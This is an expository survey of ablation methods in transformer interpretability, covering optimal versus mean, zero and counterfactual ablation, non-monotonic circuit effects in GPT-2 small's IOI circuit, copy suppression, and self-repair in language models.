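Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is based on the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without the component. "Without" means that the replacement carries no information about the prompt and the rest of the model stays unchanged. They use the best performance because any two total ablations remove the same information about the prompt, so if one does more damage than the other, the loss of that information cannot explain the difference.

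Let f(x) be the model's output distribution on prompt x, and let f(x; a) be its output distribution when the experimenter sets the component to a constant a. Define g(a) as the KL divergence between f(x) and f(x; a), averaged over the task's prompts. This is the ablation loss gap for a, because the intact model has zero divergence from itself. The optimal constant a\* minimises g.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than a\*. To prove this, let A be the replacement value, possibly random, of an arbitrary total ablation.

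- The gap is the average divergence over both the prompts and the draws of A.
- Since A is independent of the prompt, one can fix A at some value a and average over the prompts first, which gives g(a).
- The gap is therefore the average of g(A) over the draws of A.
- Every value of g is at least g(a\*), so their average is too.

The result covers zero, mean and resampling ablation, which are all total. It does not cover counterfactual ablation or noise, because the replacement then depends on the prompt and one cannot average over the prompts separately.

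There is no general formula for a\*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each token position. If the search misses the true minimum, the measured gap is too high. The mean is the best constant, and no search is needed, when the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the component's value, with coefficients that don't depend on that value. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable approximation where the downstream computation is close to linear.

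Li and Janson measured the gap for each of the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For each method, the table gives the average gap, the optimal gap as a share of that method's gap for the median component, and how well the method's ranking of the components agrees with the counterfactual ranking.

| Replacement value | Type | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
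|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | total | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | total | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | total | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | total | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | partial | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | total | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was avoidable without giving the model any more information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable damage to spoofing. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist, so they treat the correlation of 0.907 as evidence for their own method.

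The median component has nearly the same gap under both methods, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation. The difference must therefore come mostly from the few components with large counterfactual gaps, which are the ones that matter in a circuit study.

### Optimal constants in circuit discovery

The same idea extends to whole circuits, with one constant for each ablated component. The constants depend on which components the circuit leaves out, so an algorithm like ACDC, which tests deletions one at a time, would have to refit them at every step. Li and Janson instead developed a search method called uniform gradient sampling. It estimates the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit, samples ablations of varying strength, and updates the probabilities and constants together.

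Some of their improvement over earlier work comes from this search rather than the replacement value. With counterfactual ablation throughout, the search found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a gap of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable gap had about twice as many edges.

They then compared replacement values using the best circuits that the new search found for each. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The last two reductions were expected, and only their size is informative, because any given circuit has at most as large a gap with optimal constants as with means or resampled values, so the best circuit does too. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, so the 32% reduction is the most informative of the three. Optimal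 constants gave a smaller gap even though, unlike counterfactual values, they cannot leak information about the prompt. This supports the view that counterfactual values also add false information.

Optimal constants also changed a result about factual recall. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the clean activations of a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, noise cut that probability from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with a fitted constant cut it to 8.7%. This is consistent with the suspicion that noise leaves some information about the subject intact.

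With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Li and Janson chose the constant to make recovery as complete as possible, so a higher peak was expected. The low recovery elsewhere is more persuasive because it occurred despite this choice. Windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so recovery was concentrated in fewer layers with the constant. However, nobody knows where the facts are actually located, so the more concentrated result is not necessarily more accurate.

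### Whether fitting flatters the circuit

A constant cannot supply the answer to a particular prompt, because it is the same on all of them, but it can help the circuit in other ways. It acts as an extra bias term for every component downstream. If each head in GPT-2 small is represented by 64 numbers and each MLP by 768, ablating them all gives the experimenter roughly 18,000 adjustable numbers per token position. Some could push a neuron past its threshold or change where a head attends.

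The fitted constants could also correct a circuit's confidence. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits, so a large constant in a direction that doesn't affect the logits directly would shrink the contribution of everything else. A circuit with twice the model's logit difference might then match the model, partly because of the fitting.

Li and Janson offer a counterargument based on the circuits that researchers worked out by hand for IOI and the year-completion task. Under optimal ablation, these manual circuits are close to the best available for their size. The best circuits from the search had gaps only 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on year completion. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and gaps 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on year completion. Because researchers chose the manual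 circuits by studying the mechanism in detail, Li and Janson think that these circuits probably contain the important components, and that the other methods penalise them for spoofing.

That inference is reasonable if the manual circuits are right, but the same numbers have another explanation. If fitted constants can make up for a missing edge, they will help a mediocre circuit more than an excellent one and bring their scores closer together. Random circuits of the same size, with constants fitted in the same way, would show how much the fitting contributes. So would the empty circuit, which with fitted constants gives the best single guess for all prompts. Scoring on held-out prompts also helps, but it only catches constants that overfit, not a general correction to the circuit's confidence, which would carry over to new prompts.

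Optimal constants don't make ablation effects monotonic either. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, two copies of an irrelevant bit cancel. Replacing both copies with suitable constants keeps the output correct, but replacing only one with any constant makes the output wrong on half the prompts (if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1), because the remaining copy is no longer cancelled.

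### Whether "best performance" is the right question

If replacing a component's value with some constant preserves performance, the task doesn't depend on how that value varies, even if replacing it with zero or its mean failed. One such constant is therefore enough to show that the component is not needed. Li and Janson describe their measure as a test of the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task.

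Optimal ablation is less suited to finding out what the model relies on in normal operation. The optimal constant is by definition the one with which the rest of the model performs best. In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over the work of ablated name movers. If some constant makes them take over more completely, fitting will tend to select it, and the gap will understate how much the model normally uses the name movers. This might be one reason why the optimal and counterfactual gaps differ so much for a few components, though the averages alone cannot confirm it.

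The question is also separate from what happens when someone actually removes a head from a model, for instance to disable a capability. Zero ablation measures the damage in that case, unless they replace the head's output with a constant.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues claim that the ablation partly defines the task. To support this, they use tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit follows from the program. One of these programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The compiled model has two layers with one head each, but only the first MLP and the second head contribute to the output. The MLP marks each "x", and the head averages the marks over the positions so far. To do this, the head needs information about which positions came earlier, which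 it receives through a direct edge from the input.

The model uses only the position of each token from this edge, and a given position is represented the same way in every prompt. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore doesn't change the output. As a result, resampling excludes the edge from the circuit, while zero ablation includes it because zeros erase the positions.

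This had already caused a misleading result. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right for zero ablation, but they tested three search algorithms that use resampling or approximate it. Their test therefore penalized the algorithms for omitting an edge that has no effect under resampling. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with the correct circuit for resampling, and all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. However, Miller and colleagues also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of whole components, so the reference circuit was not the only difference between the tests.

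The zero-ablation circuit is correct if the task includes working out each token's position, and the resampling circuit is correct if the position is given. On this view, two replacement values may both be right even though they give different circuits.

The opposing view is that some replacement values give worse measurements than others. Miller and colleagues contrast their position with a 2024 study by Zhang and Nanda that recommends best practices for replacing activations, and Li and Janson go further by arguing for one value on principle. For example, replacing the X-Proportion edge's activation with a constant equal to the normal position signal does no damage, so by Li and Janson's definitions the whole effect of zeroing the edge is spoofing, and the edge has no importance. Miller and colleagues would call the same effect a correct finding about a larger task. The two sides disagree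 about whether a signal that never varies is part of what the component does.

For signals of that kind, Miller and colleagues have the better argument. A researcher may want to know how the model tracks position, or why it outputs a name at all, and a method that always supplies the constant part cannot answer this. But their argument does not cover every difference between replacement values. A mean, a resampled value and an optimal constant all preserve the same fixed information if the experimenter computes them at each position over the same prompts. Yet for the median component on IOI, the gap under mean ablation is about three times the gap under optimal ablation. That is hard to describe as a difference in task, and it is more natural to say that the mean adds damage of its own.

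This suggests choosing the replacement in two steps. The researcher first states what the task takes as given and rules out any value that would destroy that information. Of the remaining values, the one that adds the least false information is preferable, though the doubts about fitting still apply.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Sometimes the replacement value makes little difference. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that helps turn a token such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ablated the head's direct contribution to the output on ordinary text and looked at the cases where the head had lowered the model's loss. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of that reduction in loss with mean ablation and 33% with resampling.

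This agreement may arise because the direct path from a head to the logits is nearly linear, and in a linear computation the average effect of many resampled values equals the effect of their mean. The near-linearity of the direct path does not explain why the two replacement values also gave similar shares, 6.5% and 5.8%, when Gould and colleagues ablated only the head's influence through later components. In this experiment, the choice of path affected the result far more than the choice of replacement value.

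False information can do harm in a prompt as well as in an activation, though one study found this uncommon. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then removed parts of the prompts. In one version, they replaced the details of each trial with placeholders such as "some points". In another, they deleted the trial descriptions and kept only the person's earlier choices. The placeholders usually did less harm. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means chance, the models averaged −0.12 with placeholders and −0.26 with the descriptions deleted.

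The order clearly reversed in two of the 27 experiments. The models scored 0.20 with placeholders and 0.42 without the descriptions in one, and 0.37 and 0.57 in the other. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have treated the placeholder as a real value, which would be spoofing, though they don't use that term.

A larger model gave a similar result for zeros and means. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads that particular skills depend on. They identified five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics. Zeroing these five lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. The drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points on simple arithmetic, and 1.0 point either way on general benchmarks. The differences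 between zeros and means are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points on GSM8K.

Zeros and means were more likely to agree here because Bair and colleagues replaced only five of 1,024 heads. A keep-only test of a small circuit replaces nearly everything, so small distortions have many more chances to add up. They had also picked the five heads by zeroing random sets of heads and estimating which heads' removal hurt accuracy most. The comparison shows that heads found with zeros also matter when replaced with means, but a search with means might have found other heads. On IOI, zeroing and counterfactual ablation ranked the components of GPT-2 small quite differently, so the choice of replacement value would have affected which components were selected.

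## When removing more components does less damage

Suppose that on the IOI prompts the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference, the opposing heads subtract 1.5 and everything else adds 0.5, so the full model scores 2.0. Ablating the name movers lowers the score to −1.0, which means the wrong name has the higher logit. Ablating the opposing heads as well raises the score to 0.5, so the larger ablation does less damage. The keep-only test is also non-monotonic. The name movers alone score 3.0, or 150% of the full model's score, and restoring the opposing heads lowers this to 1.5, or 75%.

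In this example, removing one component does not change what the others contribute. The contributions add up, and the negative one is enough to make the effect of removal non-monotonic. Effects can therefore be non-monotonic even when components are independent. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, correctly warn of a separate problem with dependent components, which is that tests of sufficiency and necessity become ambiguous when the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present.

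### The damage from a set as a sum of interactions

In real models the components do react to each other. To keep track of this, let δ_A = v(M) − v(M∖A) be the damage from ablating a set A. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula, the Möbius transform, to split such effects into one term for every group of components. They apply it to the whole vector of logits, but it works equally well for the logit difference. The interaction of a group T is

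I_T = Σ (−1)^{|T|−|A|} δ_A, summed over all subsets A of T.

The interaction of a single component i is the damage from ablating it, δ_i. For a pair, it is δ_{ij} − δ_i − δ_j, the damage from ablating both minus the damage from ablating each alone. For three components, it is the damage from ablating all three minus their single and pair interactions. Adding up the interactions of all the groups inside a set S gives exactly δ_S, the damage from ablating all of S.

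Now suppose that S is already ablated and the experimenter ablates i as well. The extra damage is

I_i + Σ I_{ij} + Σ I_{ijk} + …, with j, k and so on drawn from S.

The function v is monotonic exactly when this sum is nonnegative for every i and S. Because S can be empty, a single component with a negative I_i is enough to violate this condition, as the opposing heads above do.

Positive interactions cannot cause a reversal if the single effects are also positive or zero. These interactions arise when components can stand in for each other, as backup heads do for the name movers. Gong and colleagues found that zeroing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Zeroing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

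Negative interactions arise when one component depends on another. If two heads form a chain and losing either one breaks it completely, ablating one head does damage d and ablating both also does d, so the interaction is −d. The second ablation adds no damage, but it doesn't reduce it either. For damage to fall, the negative interaction must more than cancel the second component's own effect. This happens in the XOR network described earlier, where deleting either copy of the irrelevant bit alone does damage d and deleting both does none, so the interaction is −2d.

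Both positive and negative interactions occur in the IOI circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports negative interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, for all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the heads that detect the repeated name, as one would expect of a chain. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested how well adding effects predicts the result of ablating varying numbers of heads from several groups on an IOI-style task. An additive model with a separate effect for each group explained about 75% of the variance in held-out ablations. Adding effects, as in the opening example, is therefore a fair first approximation, but it leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained.

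### Copy suppression

The negative name movers are a real case of opposing components. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. On an IOI prompt, the right answer is itself a copied name, so the same mechanism lowers the correct logit.

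Part of their evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the head's input encodes a prediction of a token, the head attends most strongly to that token in 95.7% of cases. McDougall and colleagues then mean-ablated everything in the head's direct output except copy suppression. The resulting KL divergence from the intact model was 23.1% of the divergence from mean-ablating the whole direct output, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of what the head does.

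Copy suppression lowers the model's loss on text in general, so an IOI circuit that leaves out head 10.7 lacks something the model does on every IOI prompt.

A copy-suppressing head can act only when there is a prediction to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues found that on IOI the name movers entirely control the negative heads. The amount that the opposing heads subtract should therefore depend on the name movers, but the opening example assumed that it is always 1.5. The table compares the two assumptions.

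| Components running | Opposition is fixed | Opposition needs the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| all except the opposing heads | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| all except the name movers | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| all except both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| name movers only | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the right-hand column, removing the name movers lowers the score by only 1.5, because the opposing heads stop lowering it once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after this ablation to the two negative heads. Removing the opposing heads afterwards doesn't change the score, so only one of the two reversals in the opening example still occurs. Removing the opposing heads while the name movers are running still raises the score, and keeping only the name movers still gives 150%.

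*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the effect of head 10.7 becomes positive (+0.27) once the name movers are ablated. Whether this head counts as opposing therefore depends on what the experimenter has already removed, and removing components in a different order can change the shape of the curve.

### Heads whose removal improves the model

Opposing components also occur in other tasks and larger models. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a language model better at a task. They used three models, each with about three billion parameters, and four tests covering arithmetic, programming, reading comprehension and common-sense sentence completion. For each model and test, they zeroed every head in turn, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all groups of up to three of them. They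 chose the best group on one set of examples and measured its effect on another.

Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3% on the same test and from 47.8% to 53.0% on programming. Most of the other gains were between one and three percentage points, and some may be noise. For example, SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points in programming is eight problems out of 500.

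These improvements are less likely to be artifacts of the ablation method than a drop in performance would be, because abnormal activations should rarely produce more correct answers on new examples. Zeroing a head could still help for a mundane reason, such as correcting a bias towards one answer or output format. The experiments therefore show that removing the heads helps, but they don't establish what the heads were doing.

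Nguyen and colleagues also prove that training can produce such heads, using a small attention model with two equally common tasks. Each input is randomly 1 or −1. In task A the model receives u and w and should output b·w, ignoring u. In task B it receives u and z and should output a·u + c·z. The model must treat u the same way in both tasks, so the best compromise is to multiply it by a/2, which leaves a squared error of a²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues show that gradient descent from a small random start concentrates the conflicting feature, u, in a particular head. Removing that head cuts the error on task A to zero but raises it on task B to a², so the average error doubles.

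The model in this proof is optimal for its training objective, yet one of its heads harms task A. Similarly, head 10.7 helps on general text but lowers the logit difference on IOI. Training only keeps what is useful on average, while circuit studies usually measure one narrow task. This weakens a main reason for expecting monotonic effects, which is the idea that training keeps what is useful.

### Longer removals that restore the prediction

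The cause of a reversal is less clear when researchers remove components from a long ranked list. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this on four models. The components were single MLP units and single channels of an attention head's output, which are much smaller than whole heads. For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by how much they added to the predicted token's logit, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on, recording each time whether the prediction changed.

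In 11–28% of cases, a prediction that changed at one length changed back at some greater length, which would not happen if effects were monotonic.

| Model | Predictions tested | Changed at some length | Of these, non-monotonic | Worst overshoot by bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small design, retrained | 39 | 25 | 28% | 4 |
| same design, sigmoid units | 38 | 37 | 11% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 33 | 31 | 16% | 16 |
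| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 29 | 17% | 25 |

The percentages are based on only 122 cases, 21 of them non-monotonic. This is enough to show that reversals happen, but not that one model has more of them than another.

The last column concerns bisection, a quick way to search for the shortest removal that changes the prediction. Suppose removing the top 3, 4 or 5 components changes the prediction, removing 6 to 20 restores it, and removing 21 or more changes it again. A bisection over lengths 1 to 32 first tests 16, where the prediction is intact, and so discards all shorter lengths. It ends at 21, although 3 would have been enough. It can never end too low, because it always returns a length at which the prediction changes. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst error was 25 components. Oskin points out that medians over many predictions barely show these errors, because bisection was exact in 84–100% of cases.

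Oskin explains the reversals by shared inputs and self-repair. Removing the top k components takes away inputs that lower-ranked components rely on, so the next removal acts on a model that has already changed. This is plausible, but a reversal can also happen without interaction between components, because they are ranked only by their effect on the predicted token, while the outcome also depends on its rivals. Suppose the predicted token leads its rival by 1.0. One component adds 2.0 to the predicted token and 0.5 to the rival, and another adds 1.0 to the predicted token and 2.0 to the rival. Removing the first component puts the rival ahead by 0.5, and removing both puts the predicted token back ahead by 0.5. Ranking components by their effect on the difference between the two tokens would remove this cause and show how much shared inputs and self-repair explain.

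Oskin also ran the reverse test, keeping a set of components and ablating the rest. Oskin chose these sets by tracing each prediction back through the components that fed it, with a threshold that controlled how many inputs to follow. On three of the four models, keeping a larger set sometimes preserved fewer predictions. For Llama-3.2-1B, sets of 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components preserved 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of predictions.

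### Telling the model from the instrument

Oskin treats the keep-only reversals as a failure of the test, arguing that "a set that genuinely produced a prediction could not do worse when enlarged". The opening example is a counterexample. Suppose the 3.0 comes from three name movers that add 1.0 each. One name mover alone produces the right answer, with a score of 1.0. Enlarging the set to include the opposing heads lowers the score to −0.5, which is wrong, and then adding the other two name movers raises it to 1.5, which is right again.

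Oskin's measurements suggest this could happen in practice. Across 18 models, the contributions that push against the predicted token total a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin also notes that zeroing everything outside a circuit removes these opposing contributions and can raise the predicted token's logit above its normal value. Restoring some of them could then lower it again.

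However, there is also evidence against the measurement method. In a separate comparison on Oskin's main model, 33% of predictions survived a keep-only test with zeros as the replacement value, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. When Oskin instead removed the same components from an otherwise intact model, results for the three replacement values agreed to within seven points. The keep-only result therefore reflects the choice of replacement value at least as much as it reflects the circuit.

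A researcher who finds a reversal therefore needs a way to tell the two apart, and should first rule out chance. If the Llama sweep used the same 32 predictions as the removal sweep, the fall from 12% to 0% is a change in four predictions. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this dip is weak evidence. Oskin gives a clear example of how small samples can mislead. The traced sets beat equally large sets taken straight from the ranking by 54% to 32% on 28 predictions, but lost by 60% to 65% on 150.

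If the reversal persists in a larger sample, the most direct check is to find the components that lower the score when restored and measure their direct contribution to the logit difference in a normal run, where ablation can't distort it. If that contribution is negative, and ablating only these components raises the score, then they work against the correct answer in the intact model. The negative name movers meet both conditions. If the components contribute positively in a normal run and lower the score only when most of the model is ablated, the reversal is more likely an artifact of the measurement, although a strong negative interaction between components could produce the same pattern.

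The interaction formula helps with that last ambiguity, because the researcher can measure the single and pair effects and check whether they predict the size of the reversal. With few components, the researcher can even measure every subset. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) evaluated all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, and with such data one can check directly whether v is monotonic over those heads. The experiment also shows why measuring only single effects is not enough, since heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

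Changing the replacement value is another useful check, but a genuine reversal may appear with zero ablation and not with mean ablation, or vice versa. This is because some opposing contributions are nearly constant across prompts, and zeroing removes the constant part while mean ablation leaves it in place. On Oskin's main model, about three quarters of the mass on both sides was nearly constant. The direction of an effect should persist more often than its size. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, the three pairs of head groups kept the same order of interaction strength under means and zeros, but the gap between the top two fell from 0.75 with means to 0.41 with zeros, while the three-way interaction rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

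Adding components in random order is also a useful check. If faithfulness dips at the same sizes in random order as in the circuit's own ranking, the dip has little to do with the circuit. Tests for off-distribution activations examine the ablation method more directly.

### Reversals on a single prompt

The score for a single prompt can vary far more than the average across prompts. Wu and colleagues follow one subject–verb prompt as the circuit grows. The score's distance from 1 was 0.267 with 31 edges, but it reached about 80 with larger circuits.

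The small divisor described earlier inflates the distance by the same factor at every circuit size, so the raw gap between circuit and model must also have grown about 300-fold.

Wu and colleagues explain the shape by comparing the circuit and the model as functions over all the task's prompts. On any one prompt, a small circuit may happen to agree with the model despite being wrong on almost all the others, while a larger circuit may be further off despite being closer overall. Averages over many prompts are less affected by such coincidences, but they can also dip, as the average for the adversarially trained IOI model did between 2,000 and 8,000 edges.

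Cancellation could produce the same pattern. If some edges contribute 0.50 on a prompt and others contribute −0.49, the full effect is 0.01. Removing both groups changes the effect by only 0.01, but removing just the second leaves an effect 50 times the model's. Cancellation would then explain both the small divisor and the large swing.

To reduce the noise, Wu and colleagues use the worst-case convention, which they call "pessimistic". The pessimistic distance can only fall or stay level as the circuit grows. It prevents a lucky match at 31 edges from counting as success, which is sensible when the goal is to find how many edges are enough. They also repeated their analyses with the ordinary score and found broadly the same trends with more noise.

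However, the score hides the reversals. In the opening example, suppose a method adds the name movers first, then the rest, then the opposing heads. The logit difference goes from 3.0 to 3.5 to 2.0, and the distance from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0. The pessimistic curve is 0.75, 0.75, 0, so it no longer shows the rise that suggested the last group opposes the others. A circuit's score also depends on edges outside it. Two methods could find the same 31 edges and receive different scores because they rank the remaining edges differently.

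Wu and colleagues justify the adjustment by assuming that the circuit's underlying algorithm improves as edges are added. A monotonic pessimistic curve cannot support that assumption, because the adjustment would make any curve monotonic. Plotting both the adjusted and unadjusted curves avoids this problem and takes no extra computation.

### Pruning, bisection and the smallest circuit

Cancellation can make greedy pruning stop too early, even when the method judges a circuit by its distance from the full model. Suppose the three name movers contribute 1.0 each, the opposing heads contribute −1.5 as a single block, and the rest contributes 0.5. The full model then scores 2.0, and we let a circuit's score differ from that by up to 0.75. The algorithm can delete the rest, which leaves 1.5. Deleting a name mover would then give 0.5, and deleting the opposing heads would give 3.0. Both are too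 far from 2.0, so the search stops with four parts, even though two name movers alone would give exactly 2.0.

Testing deletions in pairs or larger groups, especially groups that mix positive and negative components, would find this smaller circuit, but it is not obviously a better one. It leaves out a name mover, the opposing heads and the rest, and scores 100% because the effects of these omissions cancel. On prompts where the opposing heads subtract only 0.5, the full model would score 3.0 and the same circuit 67%. The smallest circuit that reaches a target may therefore be small because its errors offset each other.

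It therefore helps to say in what sense a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses, from weakest to strongest. The last column shows what a search over n components can guarantee when the test is not monotonic.

| Sense | What must hold | Search that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | deleting some particular component makes the circuit fail | binary search, about log n tests |
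| locally minimal | deleting any one component makes it fail | repeated greedy passes, up to about n² tests |
| subset-minimal | deleting any group makes it fail | greedy passes do not guarantee it |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit passes anywhere in the model | greedy passes do not guarantee it |

If ablation effects were monotonic, the greedy result would move from the second row to the third, but not to the fourth. For example, if one route to the answer has a single component and another has three, a search that deletes the single component first will end with three components, even though one would have been enough.

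Bisection gives only the first row, but testing every size is often practical. On Oskin's main model, about 53 components carry 90% of a typical prediction, so a full sweep takes about 53 runs, compared with six for bisection. When a full sweep takes too many runs, the researcher can test a sample of sizes on both sides of the answer and report both the smallest size that passed and the size from which every larger circuit tested also passed.

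## Weakening one component by degrees, and how the model responds

A full ablation gives two measurements, one with a component's normal activation and one with the replacement. If the damage is smaller than expected, these measurements cannot show whether later components switched on to compensate or had been responding to the component all along. Changing the activation gradually can help, because the two kinds of response differ at intermediate values. The first studies of self-repair relied on full ablation and left the question open.

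### The Hydra effect

After Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in the IOI circuit, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in factual recall in *The Hydra Effect*. They ran a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond, averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

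For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, which the paper calls erasure, but they lowered it less when an attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

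In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also roughly proportional to the loss, most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the clearest case of compensation in the study was mostly reduced opposition rather than a backup taking over. The model was trained without dropout, which rules out Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout produces self-repair.

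McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x normally equals u. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and jumps to u otherwise. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, but halving x would distinguish them. Under erasure, f would shrink to −u/2 and y would stay at 0, while under self-repair, taken literally, f would jump to u and y would rise to 1.5u.

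### Why repair is noisy

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many later heads in several model families showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them.

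The explanation there is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left is scaled up. The change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

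Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the ablation removes the head's entire contribution of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, even on tokens where the head had been helping. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

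On average, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. Rescaling affects a logit difference less than a single logit, since it multiplies only the gap between the two answers. A 2% rescaling would add just 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI.

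Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. This overstates how concentrated the repair is, because they picked the top neuron after seeing the response, and many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions. The strongest repairing neurons also varied between prompts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

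The amount of repair varied just as much, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

### Splitting the repair into parts

For IOI, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the heads that copy the answer name and measured the repair, which is the gap between those heads' direct contribution to the logit difference and its actual fall. The paper divided the repair exactly into three parts: copy-suppression heads subtract less, the remaining heads and MLPs change their contributions, and the final normalisation changes.

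With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, only about a third, and the other components supplied 0.51. The 0.51 is a net figure that would also include the effect of any MLP neurons that oppose the answer less after the ablation, so it is not all due to backups.

How much of the loss is made up depends heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up about 0.55, so its logit difference ended slightly above normal. The 12-billion-parameter model's logit difference stayed 0.38 below normal. Copy suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover much more when that suppression weakens.

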